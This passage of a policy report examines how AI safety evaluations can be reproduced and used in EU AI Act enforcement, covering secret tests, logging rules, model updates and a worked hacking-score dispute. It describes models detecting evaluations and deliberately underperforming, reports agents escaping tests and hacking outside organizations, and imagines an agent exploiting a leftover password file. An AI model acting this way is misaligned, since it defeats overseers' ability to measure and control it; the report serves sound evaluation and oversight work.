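A simpler first step would be to compare only the scoring. One institute would run the model and send the same saved transcripts to all the others, which would mark them without seeing each other's verdicts. This would show how much institutes disagree about what counts as a dangerous answer. The network did something close to this in July 2025, when Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's marks on the English tasks. In the proposed test, each institute would instead mark the transcripts from scratch, and the institutes would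 publish how often they agreed.

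## Reproducing tests that must stay secret and models that change

In their earliest joint exercises, the government institutes shared their tasks and tested open models that every participant could run. But a regulator that wants to know whether a closed model could help someone make a biological weapon usually can't publish the questions, and it may not be able to get the same version of the model a year later.

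### How publication can spoil a test

Anyone can repeat a published test. But developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and that text can include the questions along with their answers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of questions of a certain kind and has memorized a fifth of the ones in a benchmark. If the memorized questions are no easier than the rest, its expected score is

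$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 68\%.$$

A regulator could check for this by writing new questions of the same kind, but it would need many. With 200 old and 200 new questions, the standard error of the difference is about 4.8 points, so a gap of 8 points could be chance. With 800 of each, the standard error is 2.4 points.

Leaked questions can also make the score too low on a test of dangerous abilities. A developer might use published questions to train a model to refuse harmful requests. The model would then reliably refuse those questions but might still answer a similar one from a real attacker. This could happen even if nobody at the company meant to cheat.

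The answers can be dangerous too. To test whether a model can fix a failed virology experiment, evaluators need an answer key written by experts, and that key could help the people the regulator worries about.

The European Commission's Code of Practice mentions two precautions against training on test data: splitting the data into training and test sets, and respecting canary strings. A canary string is a unique piece of text that test creators put in a test's files so that AI developers can find the files and remove them from their training data. The string doesn't help if someone copies the questions without it, and it doesn't stop people from reading the answers.

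### Who can repeat a secret test

| Arrangement | Who can repeat the test | What they can repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back test set | its owner | the same questions, on any model the owner can use |
| Secure release to a regulator | the developer and the regulator | the developer's own test |
| Trusted third party | the third party, and anyone it shares the test with | the same questions, while it has access to the model |
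| New tasks from a fixed specification | anyone with the specification | the same kind of test, with different tasks |

CAISI and Scale AI keep their test sets, PortBench and DualChem, secret. This lets them compare models on the same questions for years, but outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and Ansari and colleagues found many of the faults in physics benchmarks, because they could read other people's questions. A secret test may well have as many faults, but fewer people can look for them.

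Owners can reduce this problem by showing outsiders a random sample. Under the Code, developers have to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. Five is very few. If 10% of the tasks are faulty, the chance that five samples include at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%.$$

With 50 samples, it is over 99%.

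An owner can also publish a checksum of the test file before running the test. If the developer later suspects that the owner swapped in harder questions after seeing the score, a judge can recompute the checksum from the file and compare it with the published one. A match would show that the questions had not changed, but not whether they were good questions.

Secure release to a regulator works well for checking a result a developer has already reported. The regulator gets the questions, the code and the setup, and can check whether they produce the same score. But the regulator can't use the test to surprise the developer, because the developer wrote the questions.

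A trusted third party can keep test questions secret from the developer while protecting the developer's confidential information from everyone else. The Code normally requires developers to use independent outside evaluators in their full risk assessments. These evaluators must have expertise in the risk and good information security, and must agree to protect confidential information. The Code doesn't specify exactly who qualifies, and the AI Office planned a workshop on this for July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

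Developers may prefer a third party that can't punish them. Euronews (2026) reports that leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have favored testing with the UK AI Security Institute because it has no regulatory power. A regulator might then have to ask another country's institute for the most informative results.

The last arrangement is to generate new tasks for every test. For example, a specification might call for a small company website with one security flaw from a list of 50, a random layout and a hidden password that the agent has to find. Two laboratories could each generate 200 such tasks without exchanging them. However, if a model can solve 60% of tasks of this kind, the two scores could differ by almost 10 points by chance alone (at the 95% level). To reduce that to 5 points, each laboratory would need about 740 tasks.

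One batch may also be unintentionally harder than another. The laboratories can check this by running an old open model on both. If it solves 50% of one batch and 35% of the other, they should adjust for the difference before comparing a new model's scores on the two.

A developer that has the program for generating tasks can also train on them easily, by producing thousands that cover all 50 flaws. The regulator could publish the specification but keep the program and part of the list of flaws secret. This works best for subjects such as hacking, in which software can both create a task and check the answer. Generating reliable new questions about virology would be much harder.

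### The AI Office's tender

The AI Office is buying a mixture of secret and public tests. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, a tender notice from 2025, divides the work into six lots. The total is €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A procurement adviser gave the budget for each lot in the forum post *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*:

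| Lot | Subject | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.8 million |
| 2 | cyberattacks | €2 million |
| 3 | loss of control over AI | €1.8 million |
| 4 | harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 | sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| 6 | an interface for testing agents | €1.08 million |

The contractors for the first five lots hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how each kind of harm might happen and which thresholds should cause concern. They then build new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission" and fit existing public evaluations into the same framework. They also write a reference procedure and a reporting template, brief the office on new developments, and run red teaming or uplift studies on request.

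Some of the contractors have announced their roles. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI says it leads Lot 1 with SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. FAR.AI will also do red teaming for Lot 4 as a subcontractor. The consultancy Technopolis Group is working on sociotechnical risks in a project that runs until the end of 2028, with partners including the Dutch research organization TNO and the non-profit Algorithm Audit. These announcements don't identify the contractors for cyberattacks, loss of control or the agent interface.

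SecureBio's part of the work shows why it helps to have both public and private tests. SecureBio (2026) will supply its existing Virology Capabilities Test, which OpenAI used for o3, and build new evaluations to fill gaps in the current ones. The AI Office could first run the existing test to check its setup against the developer's score, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and then run the private test with more confidence. A much lower score on the private test would be a reason to check whether the model was trained on the known questions, though the private test might just be harder.

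Only the Commission and those it trusts can repeat the private tests. Foreign institutes might get similar results with their own questions, but this would be weaker evidence if the same people wrote both sets of questions. SecureBio says it has a contract to build biological evaluations for CAISI. If it wrote similar questions for the Commission, the two could get matching scores that are wrong for the same reason.

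The reporting template and reference procedure don't have to be secret. If the Commission published them, outsiders could at least judge the method. But the notice calls for a procedure and template in each of the first five lots, so the AI Office will have to coordinate the contractors to avoid five incompatible templates.

Lot 6, which the European Commission describes as covering the safety and security of AI agents, includes software, cloud support and a method for running complex agent benchmarks. Publishing its interface would be especially useful because developers could try their models on it with harmless tasks before the Commission ran the secret ones. They would then find it harder to blame a result on an unsuitable scaffold.

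Lot 1's budget won't pay for a large supply of secret tests. Six organizations share €600,000 a year for three years, and that has to cover workshops, studies of human experts and briefings as well as new questions. Running the tests also takes staff, and the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

### Keeping the questions out of the developer's logs

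A test can stop being secret the first time someone runs it. Whenever the AI Office runs or reruns a test through a developer's API, the questions go to the developer's servers, which may save them. An employee could then read them, or the company could use them for training.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code limits this for outside evaluators, and Article 2(3) of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) limits it for tests by the Commission itself. The regulation took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

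| | Appendix 3.5 of the Code | Article 2(3) of the Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Whose tests | independent outside evaluators' | the Commission's |
| Which developers | those that have signed the Code | any that the Commission orders to give access to a general-purpose model |
| The rule | no storing or analyzing inputs or outputs from test runs | the Commission can make the developer disable logging that could track or record its access |
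| Limits | the evaluator can give express permission | only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require |

Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, a developer can use the results of outside tests done after a model's release to assess and reduce risks, but can't train on the inputs or outputs without the evaluator's express permission.

These rules are hard to check from outside. A developer's system may copy a prompt into usage records, error reports and backups, and an engineer who switches off the main log could overlook one of these other copies. The developer also knows that a special account belongs to the Commission, and could give it a different version of the model without reading any prompts. The Commission could guard against this by repeating some harmless questions from an ordinary customer's account.

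Safeguards also make it harder to keep tests secret, because a filter that blocks requests about weapons has to analyze the prompts. An evaluator who wants to test the released product would therefore have to permit automatic filtering, but could still forbid the developer from saving the text.

Switching off the logs would also prevent the developer from looking up requests to explain a problem like Epoch AI's lost reasoning setting. The Commission would therefore need its own copy of every request and reply, with the time and the model version.

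A more secure option is to run the model on a machine that the developer can't monitor. Article 2 lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, access to the servers that host it, or any access that the developer's employees have. With the weights, the Commission could keep its questions secret from the developer. But it would have to protect an extremely valuable file and run the model properly, and using a different inference engine from the developer's could change the score.

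### When the model changes

Developers can update a model without changing its name. Under the Code, if a deliberate change materially undermines the case for a model's safety, the developer must finish a new risk assessment and update its report before releasing the change. With some exceptions, it must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months. The developer must give each update a version number and list the changes to the report.

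A change to a model can invalidate a comparison even if it barely affects safety. For example, an update that makes a model put its answer in a table could break an evaluator's parser, and the AI Office might not hear about the update for months.

A regulator can detect many of these silent updates by regularly asking the model the same harmless questions. Suppose it asks 500 every week at a temperature of 0, and about 10 answers usually differ from the week before. If 60 differ one week, something has probably changed, even if the model's accuracy is the same. The cause may only be a new inference engine, so the regulator would still have to ask the developer what changed.

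Retired models are a bigger problem. The researchers who used language models to grade essays lost access to one of the models halfway through their study. The Code requires developers to keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least 10 years after release. The weights aren't on this list, and the Code's security rules allow developers to delete them. In 2031, the AI Office might be unable to repeat a test from 2026, even with a detailed description of it, because the model is no longer available.

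Safeguards can change while the weights stay the same. If a developer improves its filters in March, an evaluator who repeats a January test of the product will measure the new filters. That helps in judging whether the product is safe now, but it can't show whether the January result was right. The Code treats versions with different safeguards as versions of the same model, and developers have to describe the differences in their reports.

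Some important versions never reach the public. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off. A researcher who repeated the test on the public version might get a lower score because the safeguards worked, because the model had changed, or because the researcher was worse than AISI at bringing out its abilities. Under the Code, outside evaluators are promised access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. Such a version has no paying customers, so the developer has little commercial reason to keep it after the tests.

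### What to keep for a later rerun

The code for the test and its scaffold, the built images of the environment and a full Inspect log would cover much of what an evaluator needs to repeat a test several years later. The evaluator would also need:

- the weights of the exact version tested, with a checksum;
- the inference engine, its settings and the format of the prompts;
- the system prompt, filters and other safeguards, if they were on;
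- the weights of any model that did the grading.

Evaluators can easily overlook the grading model. If it is closed, its developer may retire it while the model under test is still available, so an open grader is safer for results that someone may need to check later.

Storing old weights costs little, since a model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte at one byte per parameter, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The risk of theft is a better reason than cost to delete them, because every copy has to be protected. The developer could keep an encrypted copy offline and give the regulator only the checksum. The regulator or an auditor would have to compute that checksum at the time of the test and again before the rerun. Otherwise, the regulator would have only the developer's word that the two files match.

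If a model's weights are gone, another evaluator can still re-grade the saved transcripts, but can't find out what the model would have done on another attempt.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. The Code's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming on it, and developers must use evaluation methods that minimize this risk.

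If a model can tell that it is being tested, repeating the test exactly would not reveal the problem. The model would get the same clues and could behave the same way each time, so ten institutes might agree on a score that is a poor guide to its behavior in real use. Keeping the questions secret only prevents the model from learning them in training. The model can still guess that an unfamiliar task is a test, for example because the company in it has three employees and a file called "flag.txt". New tasks written from the same specification may contain the same clues.

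Evaluators therefore need to repeat a test and also vary the features that make it look artificial. Suppose an agent behaves safely in 95 of 100 runs of the original test and in 80 of 100 runs of a more realistic version. The gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The agent may have recognized that the original was a test, or the realistic version may have been harder in some other way. In either case, a regulator shouldn't assume that the 95% applies to real use.

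## Using an evaluation result as evidence in enforcement

A test score alone can't show that a developer has broken the law, even if every evaluator agrees on it. The European Commission has to connect the score to a duty in the AI Act, and breaches of some duties are much easier to prove than breaches of others.

### What the developer has to do

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Systemic risk is, roughly, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Since no harmonized standard defines those protocols, a developer can use the Code of Practice to show that it has complied.

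Appendix 3 of the European Commission's Code requires rigor in general and also sets some practical requirements. The developer must match the elicitation that relevant attackers could achieve and give the model tools like the ones it will have in use. The people running the tests need relevant expertise, such as a PhD or three years of work in the field. They also need enough time, which means at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Engineers must be available to fix bugs and refusals that artificially lower the score. Lighter tests during development don't have to meet these requirements.

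The developer must also decide in advance what counts as too risky. For the main risks, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its current model hasn't reached. It must then leave a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. If the limit is 50% on a hacking test, a score of 49% is too close to be reassuring. A developer that finds the risk unacceptable must reduce it before going ahead.

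Developers set these limits themselves. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office is enforcing against definitions that it has little power over and can't easily compare. One company might set its limit at 50% and another at 70% on a different test. Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without telling companies what to choose. That would make comparisons easier, but the AI Office would still have to decide whether 70% was too high. It has some basis for doing so, because the Code requires developers to justify their tiers.

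The Code's 10-year record-keeping rule is weaker than it looks, because a developer could comply by keeping a detailed description of an evaluation without keeping the transcripts needed to regrade the answers.

Keeping records for ten years may also be too short. Under the European Commission's Implementing Regulation, the Commission has five years to fine a developer, and each official step, such as a request for documents, restarts the five-year period. The total can reach ten years, plus any time in court. For a continuing infringement, the period starts only when the infringement ends. Suppose a developer releases a badly tested model in 2027 and the infringement lasts until 2029. The Commission could still fine the developer in 2039, two years after it was free to discard its records.

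The Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, not the Code. So a developer that ignored part of the Code's Appendix 3 could argue that it had complied with Article 55 of the Act in some other way.

### When a low score removes duties

Appendix 2.2 of the Code lets a developer skip some work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one, called the safe reference model. The reference model must have gone on sale before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, or have passed a full risk assessment that the developer reported to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

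The new model qualifies for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen;
- the new model's scores on suitable benchmarks, for both general abilities and that specific risk, are all no higher than the reference model's "within a negligible margin of error";
- the developer knows of no other reason to think that the risk has materially increased.

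The developer then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk before release and doesn't have to give them free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer also no longer has to update its report every six months.

The Code doesn't put a number on "negligible", but some allowance for error is necessary. If two equally capable models are tested on ten benchmarks, the new one will beat the old one on about half of them by luck. The chance that it beats the old one on none is $0.5^{10}$, or about one in a thousand, so a strict reading would exclude almost every model that deserved the exemption.

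A generous reading has the opposite problem. Suppose both models answer the same 200 questions and get 120 right, but they disagree on 40 questions, 20 in each direction. The standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{\sqrt{40}}{200} \approx 3.2 \text{ points}.$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +6 points, so the new model's true score could be 6 points higher. If the developer only had to show that the new model was "not significantly higher", it would have a reason to use small benchmarks, because they detect fewer differences.

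The AI Office could instead ask the developer to show that the new model is at most, say, 2 points better. Drug regulators use similar reasoning when a company has to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than an existing one. With the same rate of disagreement, the developer would need about 1,900 questions to narrow the interval to 2 points either way. The Code supports this approach, since it requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors.

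Small increases could also add up. A model that qualifies can apparently become the reference for the next one if the rest of its risk assessment is complete. If each of five successive models is 2 points better than the last, the fifth is 10 points better than the original, though no single increase would have looked large. The AI Office should therefore ask for a comparison with the original reference model too.

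A developer also benefits here from a low score for the new model and a high score for the old one. It could widen the gap by giving the new model a short token limit or an unsuitable scaffold. The AI Office therefore needs the settings used for both models, even though the benchmarks are supposed to be lightweight.

If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped. A successful challenge to one model's evaluation could therefore affect several later models.

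### From a question to a fine

The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported. A case that used every step would go roughly like this:

1. The Commission asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If the answers aren't enough to judge whether the developer has complied, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under the EU AI Act's *Article 92*. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It has to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may first discuss the developer's internal testing with the company.
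3. The Commission issues an access decision. This specifies the kind of access, the deadline and, if necessary, how fast the model has to respond. The developer can't impose technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can fine it for refusing access.
4. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests. It checks for shared ownership or staff, and for contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert with reasons.
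5. The Commission opens formal proceedings, if it hasn't already done so, and sends the developer its preliminary findings.
6. The developer gets access to the file and at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence.
7. The Commission imposes a fine or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case if, for example, the information behind its decision was wrong.

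In an urgent case, the Commission can act before step 5. It can order a developer to keep a model off the market if it finds, on a first look at the evidence, that the developer has broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage. An early test score could therefore help keep a model off the market before the developer had a formal chance to challenge the score.

The known cases have not gone past the first step, a request for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. In September, a Commission spokesperson pointed out that the Commission could also evaluate models and, in extreme cases, recall them (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

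OpenAI and Anthropic are under particular scrutiny because their agents escaped from tests in the summer and hacked outside organizations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The formal requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. Uuk reports that the Commission asked both companies for more details in November, including how they had changed their risk assessments.

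By December 6, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was still assessing their replies, a spokesperson told Bloomberg. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission has not announced any Article 92 evaluation.

Even the scope of these powers is uncertain. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. A developer might therefore challenge an order to provide an unreleased version, even if that version was involved in an incident.

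### What the procedure leaves out

The Implementing Regulation covers access and procedure but sets no scientific method. It has no rules on the number of runs, the scaffold, the effort to bring out the model's abilities, the reporting of uncertainty, or how to decide between two conflicting scores. Appendix 3 doesn't fill this gap, because it applies to developers that sign the Code, not to the Commission's experts. The reference procedures that the AI Office has ordered from its contractors might help, but they are not part of the Regulation.

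The time limits make this worse. Twenty-one days is only about 15 working days, while the Code treats 20 working days as the minimum for most evaluations. A developer would probably need an extension to repeat the Commission's test properly, which the Commission can grant if the developer gives good reasons. The developer also can't see the file until it receives the preliminary findings, so it may have no earlier chance to spot a simple mistake.

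Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the developer has named in advance can read the unredacted documents. This sensibly protects secret test questions and other companies' information, but the in-house engineers most likely to recognize a fault in the model's server may have to work from a redacted copy.

The developer also has no right to see the Commission's internal documents, and it is unclear whether these include the AI Office's own test logs. The Commission could avoid a dispute over this by citing the logs in its preliminary findings, because the developer must get every document the findings mention, apart from confidential passages.

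### A dispute over a hacking score

Suppose Northlake, the invented developer of Heron 2, releases a new model, Heron 3. Northlake's safety framework requires stronger safeguards if a model can solve 50% of a set of 200 hacking tasks. Northlake reports that Heron 3 solved 82 tasks, or 41%. The Commission's expert runs the same tasks and reports that it solved 116, or 58%.

The gap is 34 tasks, more than four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation. Comparing the two sets of records might produce this:

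| Possible cause | Records to compare | What they show | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | access decision, checksums, refusals in the transcripts | Northlake's public version refused 14 tasks; the expert's version had no safeguards and solved 11 of them | 11 tasks |
| Token limit | settings, token counts | 20 of Northlake's runs stopped at 1 million tokens; the expert's runs solved 12 of those tasks after that point | 12 tasks |
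| Test environment | container images, transcripts | the expert left a password file on some machines, and the agent used it to solve 6 tasks that Northlake's run had failed | 6 tasks |
| Chance | results for each task | on the other tasks, 15 successes only for the expert and 10 only for Northlake | 5 tasks |

The first two differences favor the expert's method. Northlake's limit is about what the model can do, so the version without safeguards is the right one to test. The token limit was also too low if a real attacker could easily afford more. (Northlake's score is still useful for judging how well the public version's safeguards work.)

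The password file is the expert's mistake. Without those six tasks, the expert's score falls to 110 out of 200, or 55%. The standard error is about 3.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 62%, which includes Northlake's 50% limit.

NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, so the wording of Northlake's limit matters. If the limit covers only these 200 tasks, the expert can fix the environment and settle the question with more runs. If it covers all hacking tasks of this kind, 200 are too few. A vague limit would probably lead to a long dispute between lawyers over what it covers.

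Northlake's own logs support a stronger case. Heron 3 solved 82 of the 200 tasks, or 41%, but the token limit cut off 20 other attempts and the model refused another 14. If all 34 had succeeded, the score would have been 116, or 58%. So Northlake's test couldn't rule out that Heron 3 was above the limit, and its report was wrong to treat 41% as reassuring. This finding would stand even if the Commission threw out the expert's run because of the password file.

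Suppose Northlake had kept only a written summary and deleted the version it tested. Nobody could explain the 17-point gap, and the Commission would be unwise to claim that Heron 3 had crossed the limit. The Commission could still point out that Northlake could not show that its evaluation was reproducible or that it had left an adequate safety margin. It would have to persuade a court that this failure broke Article 55 as well as the voluntary Code, an argument it hasn't yet had to make.

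### A real dispute about the access route

A disagreement over election advice in November 2026 resembled Northlake's dispute over safeguards. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT.

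Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the website. A Meta spokesperson had earlier objected to a similar 2024 test that used developer interfaces, calling the findings "meaningless" because they didn't exactly mirror what a typical user would see (Fortune, 2024).

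"Meaningless" is too strong, because other companies build products on these interfaces and their customers ask about elections too. But Anthropic's objection matters if the claim is about people who use Claude's own website. The best way to settle it would be to ask the same questions through the interface and the website on the same day and publish every answer. The number of questions would also matter, because a small test could miss a website advantage of several points. If Claude got 33 of 100 questions wrong through one route and 25 of 100 through the other, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.4 points, assuming the answers were independent.

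Anthropic had published its own election tests, using more than 600 variations of about 200 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. A model can search the web and still give the wrong polling date, so Anthropic's figures don't contradict the nonprofit's result, and a regulator couldn't use them to correct it.

Rerunning an evaluation later might not reproduce the original result. During a study of voters' questions, Google's AI began replacing its written summaries with lists of links around February 2, 2026. States United's *AI and Elections* notes that the change seemed more pronounced for election questions than for others. Anyone who repeated the study in March could have received links in response to a question that had produced a wrong answer in January.

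The saved answers would still be evidence of what the chatbot had told someone on a particular date, through a particular route. That could be enough to show that a developer had failed to fix a known mistake, but not that Claude misleads a third of the voters who ask it for help, because their questions and settings may differ from those tested.

### How much agreement each use needs

A single surprising score is often enough reason to ask questions. If a university reported 58% for Heron 3 while Northlake reported 41%, the AI Office could ask Northlake for its logs without knowing who was right. If the university turned out to be wrong, Northlake would have lost some staff time. The developer may also have to act on an outside result without being asked, because the Code requires it to update its report when new evidence suggests that its risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

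Using scores this way would help the AI Office decide which models to examine. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it can't retest every model. An open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk, points out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and calls for more capacity to check developers' evaluation results.

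A regulator can prove that a developer skipped a required test without any agreement about scores. Suppose a developer used no outside evaluators and claimed that it couldn't find any. The Code expects it to have searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and to have promptly notified the evaluators it identified. The Commission could check the dates and the emails. It could just as easily reject a claim under Appendix 2.2 if the developer had never run a benchmark for the specific risk.

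It is somewhat harder to prove that a developer ran a test badly, because experts have to agree about the method, though not about the right score. Most evaluators would accept that a token limit is too low if it stops 20 of 200 runs, even if they disagree about what the model would have scored without it.

A claim that a model has crossed a risk limit needs much more agreement. Suppose the results of competent laboratories vary with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, the figure from the earlier example of two institutes. To be 95% confident that the average laboratory would find a score above 50%, a single laboratory would have to report at least

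$$50 + 1.645 \times 4.5 \approx 57\%.$$

With one run each from five independent laboratories, an average of about 53% would be enough. The expert's original 58% for Heron 3 meets the single-laboratory threshold but the corrected 55% doesn't, so the case could depend on one forgotten password file. However, the 4.5 points are only illustrative, and the calculation ignores the role of chance in which tasks the test includes.

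The Commission doesn't always have to prove that much. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can ask a developer to reduce a risk if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. A well-documented score of 55%, with an interval that reaches 62%, might meet that standard even though it would be a weak basis for a fine. Asking for safeguards is probably the most realistic use of a disputed score, because they can prevent harm while the evaluators work on the disagreement.

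American state law relies more on what developers publish. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law has no equivalent of Article 92, so California can't order a developer to hand over a model for the state to test. The state's easiest cases would be about missing documents or false statements. The ban on misleading statements has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, which would probably protect a developer whose honestly reported score was 17 points lower than someone else's.
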